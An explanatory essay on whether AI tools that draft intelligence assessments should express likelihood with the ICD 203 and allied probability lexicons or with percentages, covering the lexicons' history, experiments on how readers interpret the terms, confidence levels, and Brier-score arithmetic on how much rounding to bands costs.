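# Should AI Assistants in Intelligence and Security Analysis Follow the Analytic Standards on Uncertainty?

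## What do the standards require, and where does AI now draft?

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement that government analysts prepare for political leaders, officials and military commanders on a question the evidence does not settle, such as whether a foreign army will attack or who ordered a bombing. Analytic standards are the official rules for writing and reviewing these assessments. In the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, the rules include a probability lexicon, which is a short list of likelihood words that each stand for a range of percentages, or band. Intelligence agencies have recently begun to use AI systems to draft parts of assessments. These systems can give an event's probability to the nearest percentage point, which is more precise than any word on the lists. Agencies therefore have to decide whether an AI draft (text that an AI system has written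 wholly or partly, before a human approves it) should contain the prescribed word, the number, or both.

Take an invented case. An analyst's AI tool has read the reporting on Kestria, a fictional country, and puts the chance of a missile test at 78%. The draft could give that judgement in three ways:

- Kestria is likely to test a medium-range missile before 30 June.
- There is a 78% chance that Kestria will test a medium-range missile before 30 June.
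- Kestria is likely (78%) to test a medium-range missile before 30 June.

In the American lexicon, "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%, so a reader of the first version cannot tell this judgement from one only a little better than even. The second version gives the full estimate (called a numeric estimate in this debate), but a handful of intelligence reports may not support that much precision. The third version gives both, and the reader must choose which to rely on.

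### The text of ICD 203

The American rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known by its number, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive has five broad standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which concern the craft of writing an assessment. In brief, an analytic product should:

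1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgements;
3. keep the underlying intelligence apart from the analysts' assumptions and judgements;
4. assess alternative explanations and outcomes;
5. be relevant to its customers and address the implications for them;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements have changed, or not, since earlier analysis;
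8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where that helps.

The first of these calls for source descriptors, short statements of what affects a source's quality and credibility, for which a companion directive, ICD 206, has the detailed rules. The lexicon belongs to the second. It consists of two parallel sets of words over seven bands:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Band |
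|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. A product that does mix them must carry a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same probability. The bands range in width from four points at either end of the scale to 25 points for "unlikely" and "likely". Neighbouring bands share their end points, so an estimate of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely", and the directive has no rule for choosing between them. The Kestrian estimate of 78% is two points below that boundary.

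Likelihood is how probable an event or development is. The directive treats it separately from confidence, which concerns the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of source material, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Many products express confidence as a level, usually low, moderate or high. The two can vary independently. Anyone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, and an analyst with one ageing report may think an attack very likely while having low confidence in that view. Because readers easily confuse the two, ODNI bars products from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with moderate confidence that Kestria is likely to test a missile" breaks this rule, and replacing "likely" with "78%" would not fix it, since a percentage is also a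 degree of likelihood.

A word from the table does not discharge the second standard. Products should also note the causes of uncertainty, among them the type, age and amount of the information, gaps in knowledge and the nature of the issue itself. They should explain how these affect the analysis, including how far a judgement depends on assumptions, and where appropriate they should name indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. For Kestria, a passage that met all this might run:

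> Kestria is likely to test a medium-range missile before 30 June. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which rests on recent satellite images and one source with indirect access. We have no reporting on the leadership's intentions since March and assume that its testing policy has not changed. Fuel deliveries to the launch site would make a test more likely.

The likelihood is one word of that passage. An AI tool that returned only "78%" or only "likely" would omit nearly everything else the standard requires.

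### Numbers, and machines, under the directive

To express likelihood or probability, an analytic product "must use one of the following sets of terms", whereas most of the surrounding duties use the weaker "should". A product that gave 78% without a term from the lexicon would therefore break the rule as written, so the second version of the Kestrian judgement would not be allowed.

The third version is harder to judge because the directive does not address it. The better reading is that a number may stand beside the word but may not replace it. The number would have to fall inside the word's band, since products should be internally consistent under the sixth standard. A strict reader could object that "78%" is an expression of probability that comes from neither set of terms. ODNI also says consistent terms are critical to expressing uncertainty well, which might count against giving one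 judgement in two forms. But the rule specifies what analysts should use without forbidding additions, and the percentages are printed in the same table as the words. Under the eighth tradecraft standard, products should also express judgements "as clearly and precisely as possible", and individual agencies may create supplementary standards suited to their own missions.

The directive does not distinguish between text written by a person and text written by a machine. It requires "all" analytic products of the intelligence community to be consistent with the standards, and the head of each agency must ensure that the products the agency disseminates apply them properly. But the directive does not define "analytic product", so it is arguable whether the standards cover a machine-made report that only counts vehicles in a satellite image. Some clauses also presuppose a human author. They refer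 to the analyst's confidence, and they say the message that reaches the customer should be the one the analyst intended. If an AI tool wrote "moderate confidence" and the analyst approved the sentence without forming a view of the evidence, the product reports a confidence that no analyst held.

ODNI has made two technical amendments to ICD 203 since 2015. One reorganised the office of the analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation, and the other requires annual training in the standards. Neither changed the lexicon or mentioned AI. There is no public sign of a later revision up to December 2026, but the evidence for that is weak. *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list of public directives, has no newer version of ICD 203, but it also omits the two technical amendments. It does include a separate directive on artificial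 intelligence, ICD 505, from January 2025.

The recent use of the standards is better evidence that they remain in force. In February 2026 John Ratcliffe, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 of the agency's products. The CIA (2026) announced that the products did not meet the tradecraft standards of the agency and the wider intelligence community and were not independent of political consideration.

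### The British and NATO scales

British analysts use the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose standards apply across the UK's assessment bodies. NATO has its own scale in AJP-2.1, a doctrine publication on intelligence. The table compares the Yardstick, from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), with the scale in a ratification draft of AJP-2.1 and the nearest American bands.

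| ICD 203 | UK Probability Yardstick | NATO, AJP-2.1 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, 1–5% | remote chance, above 0 to about 5% | highly unlikely, below 10% |
| very unlikely, 5–20% | highly unlikely, about 10–20% | unlikely, 10–40% |
| unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, about 25–35% | unlikely, 10–40% |
| roughly even chance, 45–55% | realistic possibility, about 40% to below 50% | even chance, 40–60% |
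| likely, 55–80% | likely or probable, about 55–75% | likely, 60–90% |
| very likely, 80–95% | highly likely, about 80–90% | likely, 60–90% |
| almost certain, 95–99% | almost certain, about 95% to below 100% | highly likely, above 90% |
| *Neighbouring bands share every end point* | *Gaps of about five points between bands* | *Bands overlap at 40% and 60%* |

The gaps in the British scale are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023), the intelligence arm of the UK's Ministry of Defence, explained to the public that a continuous scale would create a false impression of accuracy. The gaps hardly matter for an analyst who thinks in round figures, but they do for an AI tool that reports whole percentages. The tool's 78% for Kestria falls between "likely", which ends at about 75%, and "highly likely", which starts at about 80%, so somebody has to move the estimate up or down to give it a term.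 An estimate of exactly 50% also has no British term.

The same words also have different meanings on the three scales. "Highly unlikely" means about 10–20% on the UK scale and below 10% on NATO's, while "highly likely" means about 80–90% on the UK scale and above 90% on NATO's, so the ranges for each phrase barely overlap. An AI tool trained on a mixture of allied documents could pick a word that is correct on one scale but wrong on the one its reader uses.

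British policy on numbers is more explicit than American policy. PHIA explains that analysts use the Yardstick's terms instead of numerical probabilities because readers might otherwise take a judgement as overly precise, when most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. This is a direct argument against putting "78%" in a draft, and it applies equally to AI, since a tool that has read a dozen ambiguous reports has no more quantitative data than an analyst who has read them. The argument concerns single figures, however, and British assessments do show readers the Yardstick with its percentage ranges. The UK rule is also less strict than the American one. In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) tells analysts that they "should" use the Yardstick, and that they should state and explain the meaning of any alternative probabilistic language. A department could plausibly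 read that as allowing a number with an explanation, even though the general policy discourages numbers.

All three systems rate confidence separately from likelihood, but in differing detail. ICD 203 mentions confidence levels without saying what makes one high or low. Under NATO's brief definitions, high confidence calls for good information from several collection capabilities, moderate confidence fits evidence that is open to more than one interpretation or is credible but uncorroborated, and low confidence goes with fragmentary information or dubious sources. British analysts use an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. An AI could imitate any of these ratings in a draft, but the rating alone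 would not show whether it had weighed the evidence in the way the rating implies.

### How to tell a good estimate from a bad one

Whether an assessment should include an AI tool's estimate of 78% depends partly on how good such estimates are. One event can't settle that, because if Kestria tests its missile, 78% looks sensible, but so would 60% or 95%. Researchers therefore judge many estimates together, mostly with two measures.

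Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they gave a 70% probability happen. The same test applies to words. Under the American table, between 55% and 80% of the events that analysts call "likely" should happen. If 95% of them do, the analysts are underconfident and should have used a stronger word.

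Good calibration is not enough to make estimates useful. Suppose half of all the missile tests that analysts ask about go ahead. A forecaster who answers "50%" every time is then perfectly calibrated and has told nobody which tests to expect. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalises this failing as well as poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

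Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose the AI tool forecast a 78% chance that Kestria would test a missile before 30 June and a 30% chance that it would recall its ambassador by the same date. Kestria tests a missile but does not recall its ambassador.

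- Missile test: (0.78 − 1)² = 0.0484
- Ambassador: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09
- Brier score: (0.0484 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.0692

If the test had not taken place, the first term would have been 0.78² = 0.6084 and the score 0.3492, worse than answering 50% to both questions. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The formula also requires a number for every forecast, so nobody can compute a Brier score for "likely" without first deciding what percentage it stands for.

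### Where AI drafts now

Intelligence agencies have used AI to sort and search data for years. Drafting is newer, and the public record of it consists mostly of a few officials' speeches.

The earliest clear case comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that the agency was circulating intelligence products that no human hands had touched, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Each carries a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows whether a machine interpreted the image or handled the dissemination, and the system generates these details automatically. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to have this information so that they could ask further questions. His description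 does not mention any estimate of how likely the machine's finding is to be right.

The CIA's plans involve written assessment more directly. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". They would also help triage material and flag trends for analysts to review. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis plans to have the tools in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

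Key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, and likelihood words matter most there. An AI tool that helps draft them may or may not use the lexicon's words in the sentences that busy readers are most likely to see. Ellis also gave AI a part in checking drafts against the standards. If the same model does both jobs, it could misuse "likely" in a draft and then miss the error when checking. According to Defense One, the CIA wants to spread its work over several vendors. This might provide a second model for the checking, but it might also mean that analysts receive drafts from models that word things differently.

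In the same speech, Ellis disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much of the work the AI did. Defense One reports only that AI generated the report. Semafor describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays reporting by Politico, calls it fully autonomous. None of the three gives the report's subject, its length or the checks it went through, so it could have been anything from a routine summary to a full assessment. It was at most a first for the CIA, because NGA was already circulating machine-made products in 2025. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects that year, and the ones The Decoder mentions, data processing and language translation, are quite different from judging what a foreign government will do.

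Officials insist that people will stay in charge. At the end of June 2026, Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which is the right way to go", though he also promised to take "smart risks" with the technology and correct course along the way (Insurance Journal, 2026). Other agencies' public plans have less to do with drafting. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September, in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to speed up searches that now take days or weeks. ODNI is preparing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI across the agencies. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* describes an effort centred on cybersecurity and information technology, and does not mention how an AI draft should express uncertainty.

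In their reported remarks, neither Ellis nor Whitworth explained whether the machines' output uses lexicon words, numeric estimates or both. For the CIA's tools, ICD 203 requires any finished analytic product that states a likelihood to include at least a word from its table, whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft.

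## Why do agencies prescribe words, and do readers understand them?

The American lexicon grew out of a misunderstanding. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint assessment they write for senior officials, on whether the Soviet Union's satellites would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase meant. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

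In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled that he then put the same question to his colleagues on the board. Their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 to odds of 80 to 20. They had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was likely. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier ones hid the same disagreement.

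### Kent's chart and its opponents

Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to match phrases to odds. They first gave each of eleven phrases a number, but abandoned this because the evidence in most estimates was too inexact for such fine distinctions, and because no phrase would convey exact odds even when analysts could reach them. For their second chart, they started with the numbers and used only five bands.

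| Kent's term | Chance | Range this gives |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Kent kept the word "possible" outside these bands. Analysts were to use it, without an adjective, for an important event that was neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. ICD 203's table has no such term. An AI tool that returns a percentage for every question has no equivalent either, so its "50%" could mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is hardly any evidence.

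The chart never became a rule in Kent's time. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets" as opposed to the "mathematicians", thought it gave language a false precision. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without specifying them. Senior officials also rewrote drafts as they pleased, and the number of synonyms grew. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading colleagues one at a time.

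*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark in the same issue of the CIA's journal, contains evidence for both camps. Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to 41 expressions. He counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70% of answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common answer. Sixteen expressions met this standard, including "probably", "likely" and "almost certainly". "Serious possibility" did not, with answers spread from roughly 25% to 95%. Policy officers also tended to assign lower odds than analysts did, and the error over Yugoslavia was in the same direction. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers.

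A few words already had a fairly stable meaning in 1964. A list limited to those words would have removed the worst confusion, but not all of it, because Wark's test for consensus allowed a spread of 20 points.

### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, had been the agency most willing to adopt Kent's terms, and it printed a table of them inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976 it went further and put percentages in the text. Readers had pressed for the change, above all Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who had complained repeatedly about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, later explained to Marchio (*If the Weatherman Can*, 2014) that if weather forecasters could use numbers, so could intelligence analysts.

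The Intelligence Community Staff's *Review of National Intelligence* (1976) describes the trial, in which analysts added two ratings to selected notices and appraisals. They gave the probability of a judgement as a percentage and their confidence in the source material as a letter (A for high, B for medium, C for low). The agency then asked 750 readers of the notices whether this was useful, and 128 replied. A majority favoured the percentages, which they felt increased their confidence in the information and in the agency's judgement, and made briefings based on the material more credible. Few were enthusiastic about the letters.

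That summer the agency extended percentages to all major judgements in its notices and dropped the letters. Vice Admiral W. D. Robertson, who ran the agency's production, thought that using numbers encouraged analysts to consider alternatives and how likely each was. The agency also commissioned a course in statistical concepts, which 210 students, 134 of them from DIA, had taken by early 1979. However, one CIA analyst who took the course found no support in his office for using what it taught.

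The survey is weaker evidence for using numbers than it seems. Only 17% of the readers replied, and those who cared about the question were probably the most likely to do so. The agency asked whether they found the percentages useful but did not test how they interpreted the old or new wording. Readers' greater confidence was a benefit only if the estimates were accurate, and nobody could show that they were. Don Mathis, who wrote notices at the time, told Marchio that the agency had not consistently tracked the accuracy of its judgements. He also thought some analysts had too little training.

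The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for about two more years. No known document explains why it ended. In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), Marchio attributes its end mainly to the departure of its patrons, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Lieutenant General Eugene Tighe, had already doubted that anyone could quantify uncertainty usefully. Several analysts in the trial had warned that a percentage would suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's "hunch" could justify. Scandals, budget cuts and crises abroad also occupied the agencies.

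There was also little demand for numerical probabilities. In April 1977 the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published a study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence. The readers seemed content with words like "probably", even though the study acknowledged that such words did not mean the same to everyone. None of those interviewed cited the experiments with numbers as an example to follow. Readers' satisfaction is poor evidence that a format works, because people who misread a word rarely find out. The trial did show that an agency could use percentages in routine reporting for well over a year.

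### From the Iraq failure to a compulsory list

Words remained the norm for the next quarter of a century, though a 1983 NIE on the Soviet space programme defined its terms on a five-step percentage scale, and at least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages for key judgements. In an October 2002 estimate, the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had continuing programmes for weapons of mass destruction. They attached confidence levels to their judgements without explaining what those levels meant.

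Congress responded in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The law called for evaluations of whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". That wording did not specify how analysts should do this. In 2005 the National Intelligence Council began printing an explanatory box titled "What We Mean When We Say" in the NIEs it produces. The box arranged terms from "remote" to "almost certainly" along a line, with no percentages. Mark Lowenthal, the senior official who had asked for such a page, thought it was an intellectual success but wondered whether policymakers ever read it.

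The first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. It required analysts to state a level of confidence and explain its basis, but it did not define the levels. Over the next year, officials drafted standards for expressing likelihood but never approved them. In 2011 the National Research Council, advising the Director of National Intelligence, recommended attaching numeric probabilities to forecasts "whenever possible". The 2015 revision introduced the present table instead. Other countries had made much the same choice. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all the intelligence organisations that adopted policies on communicating probability after the Iraq failure chose standardised words.

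Marchio, who led a rewrite of ICD 203 in 2014, reads the 2015 table as allowing more than its wording suggests. He describes the published version as including an option to use numeric probabilities or equivalent language. His recollection cannot override the directive's "must use", but it supports the reading that a percentage may appear beside the word. The matter is still unsettled. He reports that in September 2025 ODNI was considering a second revision in which the expression of uncertainty would be a major element, possibly with colour and shading to show degrees of it.

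### The argument for words

The oldest argument for using words instead of percentages is that percentages imply more precision than analysts have. Kent made this argument against his own first chart, DIA's analysts made it in 1976, and British policy is based on it today.

Alan Barnes ran a Canadian intelligence unit that printed numbers beside words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) recounts that his staff resisted at first. They objected most to percentages, because readers might think the figures came from scientific measurement, so the unit compromised on scores out of ten. Barnes reported that people grew used to the scores, which drew more attention to the judgements and made the uncertainty more transparent. This is a manager's account of his own reform, and it is better evidence of analysts' habits than of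 what readers believed.

A more basic reply is that words convey imprecision badly. The directive sets the width of "likely" at 25 percentage points, whether the analyst has a dozen good sources or one poor one. An analyst who wants to show how rough an estimate is needs a range that can widen or narrow with the evidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, suggest dropping the words and letting analysts report their own ranges. In their example, an analyst's range is 75–85%, which straddles "likely" and "very likely", so either word would misreport it.

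The worry applies to AI drafts too, but whether the second digit of a tool's 78% is informative depends on the tool's accuracy, which we can't determine by choosing a format.

Words also suit how senior officials take in intelligence. They hear much of it in short spoken briefings and pass it on from memory. The argument is that they will remember and repeat "likely" more reliably than "78%", and it has some support in psychology. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) draws on fuzzy-trace theory, an account of risk communication that stresses the gist of a message, meaning its bottom line in context. Decision-makers often lack the specialist knowledge to interpret an analysis, so a bare figure may tell them little. Kent had conceded something similar to the poets, that many readers are poets too and miss careful gradations.

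DIA's readers said that percentages made briefings more credible, which is some evidence the other way. The idea of gist does not clearly favour the lexicon either, because a policymaker who hears "likely" still has to work out what follows from it. A sentence of explanation would help whether the draft gave a word or a number.

Words can also push readers in a direction the analyst did not intend, which is a concern for an agency that wants to inform policy without steering it. Kent noticed that a 30% chance of something dangerous is serious, yet calling it "improbable" invites the reader to dismiss it. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read descriptions of a medical treatment. Almost three times as many endorsed it when the description gave it "some possibility" of working as when it called success "quite uncertain", although a separate group assigned the two phrases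 the same probability.

The last argument for prescribing words is that it helps agencies agree. Many people work on a joint assessment, and a short list of terms lets them write in the same way despite their different habits. It also lets readers compare reports from different offices, and it keeps committees from arguing over whether the chance is 72% or 76%, a difference that rarely matters to the decision. This reasoning is sound, but a shared list is useful only if people give its terms the same meanings. Kent's colleagues agreed on a phrase and still meant different things by it. The case for the lexicon therefore depends on whether printing a table of definitions makes readers follow it.

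### What readers make of the words

The first large tests came from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a chance above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Some readers could click through to the official table, while others saw the range in brackets beside the word. In one study, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, interpretations matched the guidelines 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. In another, readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with words alone, 19% with the table and 30% with the brackets, so the table did not help. When the table was a click away, readers opened it for about one item in eight.

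The IPCC's ranges are confusing because "likely" officially includes everything that is "very likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with the American lexicon, which avoids this problem. They showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors meant. They were randomly assigned to one of four formats: the word alone, a link to the full table, a pop-up shown on hovering over the word, or the range in brackets.

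They scored each answer on whether the reader's best estimate fell inside the official band and on how much the reader's range overlapped with the band. Overlap is the part the two ranges share, divided by the full span they cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official band is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, for a score of 53%.

Mandel and Irwin thought this second measure was too harsh because it penalises readers for being more precise than the table. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% is entirely within the table's 55–80% band but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data using the share of the reader's range that lies inside the band, which gives that reader 100%. They also discarded contradictory answers that the first team had rearranged.

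| Format | Best estimate inside band (Wintle and colleagues) | Best estimate inside band (Mandel and Irwin) | Overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Overlap (Mandel and Irwin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 59% | 60% | 32% | 51% |
| Link to table | 64% | 67% | 39% | 60% |
| Pop-up | 65% | 68% | 40% | 60% |
| Band beside the word | 82% | 83% | 66% | 82% |

In both analyses, the link to a table, which is closest to what agencies do now, raised the share of correct best estimates by only five to seven points. Printing the band beside the word raised it by 23 points. Fewer than half of the readers with a link ever opened the table, and those who did used it for an average of two of the eight items. Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely". In the re-analysis, only 55% of best estimates for it fell inside the band, compared with 77% for "very likely".

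Even the 82% figure overstates how well the lexicon communicates probabilities. If an analyst means 78% and the reader understands 57%, the experiment's scoring treats that as a success, because both figures fall within the range for "likely". The sample also limits the finding, since more than half of the participants lived in Australia and 3% in the United States, and none had to act on what they read. Experienced officials may know the terms better, though Wark's survey is a reason not to assume so.

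Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lexicons from the way people already use the words. One of their methods used membership functions, which record how well each probability fits a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For "very likely", 27% might score 0 and 85% close to 1. The researchers averaged these scores across people to get a curve for each phrase, then set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed. They derived a lexicon from a small group of Canadian analysts and checked it on a small British group. People understood the new lexicons better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

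Wintle and colleagues tried the same approach with 809 of their participants and found that the results fit ICD 203 reasonably well, though not for every term. Without context, participants put "likely" at 75% on average and "unlikely" at 22%, both further from 50% than the midpoints of the official bands (67.5% and 32.5%). Redrawing the bands would help somewhat and require no extra effort from readers, but they would still see only a band when the analyst or AI tool had a narrower range in mind.

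In another experiment by Mandel and Irwin, readers did as well with a numerical range alone as with a word and its range. The 1,202 participants read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which used a term from the NATO scale, the term with its range, or the range alone. Both formats with numbers produced much better agreement than the word alone. Among those who saw only a word, the median estimate for both "likely" and "unlikely" was close to 50%. Many of these readers had answered exactly 50%, perhaps to say that they did not know. Once the researchers excluded them, the medians moved into the official ranges, but answers in the word-only group were still closer to 50% than those of people who had seen the range alone.

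Some professional readers also interpret probability words inconsistently. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Most lay participants preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about evenly split. Majorities of both groups found numbers more informative. Participants gave their best numerical estimates of "likely" and "unlikely", and separately gave upper and lower limits for each word. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay participants gave answers that contradicted each other.

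These results favour printing numbers, but mostly the official band for each word, because that is what the experiments with brackets put beside it. In "Kestria is likely (55–80%) to test a missile", the band defines "likely" and adds no further information about Kestria. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may mistake the band for the analyst's own range of uncertainty about the event. "Likely (78%)" avoids that mistake because the number is an estimate, but readers still need the table to see why 78% is "likely" and 81% is "very likely". Barnes's unit printed single values like this, but he did not run a controlled test of how readers understood them.

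### How readers misread confidence

Confidence levels have a shorter and more confused history than likelihood words. Kent's essay does not discuss them. A National Intelligence University study, which ODNI released in 2024, traces their early use to the 1950s, when they expressed margins of error around estimated quantities such as Soviet production. Analysts later applied confidence levels to judgements about intentions and politics, for which there was no statistical formula.

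The study found that agencies broadly agreed on three levels of confidence but disagreed on the criteria for each. All gave the most weight to the quality of sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many products seemed to default to "moderate". Senior readers complained, particularly when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, banned that combination in the most important products, and ICD 203 made the ban a general rule in 2015. The confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

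Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences cannot solve the problem, because the two are less independent than the rule implies. In the paper's example, which uses imaginary countries, analysts can sensibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that they have moderate confidence in this judgment. The paper considers it nonsensical to say, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, since evidence weak enough to justify "low" should have kept the analysts from saying "almost certainly". An AI tool that fills in likelihood and confidence as separate fields may well produce such pairs, so a checker of AI drafts could look for them.

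In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, confidence terms moved participants' estimates more than they changed the width of the range around them. In principle, lower confidence should widen the range and leave its centre alone, but both analysts and lay readers made this mistake. Someone who reads that a missile test is likely, with low confidence, may therefore conclude that it is not very likely.

The same confusion arose in a dispute in June 2025. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the press obtained a preliminary DIA assessment that the strikes had set the country's programme back by only a few months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who maintained that the damage was devastating, stressed that the report was preliminary and of low confidence. Both points were correct, as could be expected within days of an attack on buried sites. But low confidence in an estimate is a reason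 to treat it as tentative and wait for more evidence. It does not support the opposite conclusion, which rested on the same early and incomplete information.

The National Intelligence University paper sets out four options for confidence levels: improve the guidance, define them more soundly, replace them, or leave them unchanged. It lists AI among the reasons to reconsider them, since AI may offer new ways to calculate and convey uncertainty. A numeric estimate would solve only part of the problem. Printing "78%" might stop readers from lowering the likelihood when they see "moderate confidence", although the experiments here did not test that. Readers still would not know what "moderate" meant.

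## How much is lost when estimates are rounded into seven bands?

Even a reader who has memorized the American lexicon learns less from "likely" than from "78%". Without other information, that reader's best guess is the middle of the band, 67.5%. The Brier score can measure the difference.

### The arithmetic of a midpoint

Suppose an event has probability p and the assessment reports r instead. The event happens with probability p, for a score of (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a score of r². The expected score is therefore:

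p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects the unpredictability of the event itself, so even a forecaster who knows p exactly cannot avoid it. The term (p − r)² is the penalty for reporting r instead of p. If the true chance of a Kestrian missile test is 78%, the unavoidable part is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. Reporting 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely", adds (0.78 − 0.675)², or about 0.011, which makes the expected score about 6% worse.

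An estimate of 78% is close to the edge of its band, and estimates nearer the middle lose less. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band of width w, and x is its distance from the midpoint, the average penalty is:

(1/w) ∫ x² dx, taken from −w/2 to w/2, = w²/12

For "likely", that is 0.25²/12, or about 0.005.

| Band in ICD 203 | Width | Average penalty | Penalty at the edge of the band |
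|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; almost certain | 4 points | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| very unlikely; very likely | 15 points | 0.0019 | 0.0056 |
| unlikely; likely | 25 points | 0.0052 | 0.0156 |
| roughly even chance | 10 points | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |

If estimates were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, rounding would add an average penalty of about 0.0033 to an unavoidable 0.17, making the scores about 2% worse.

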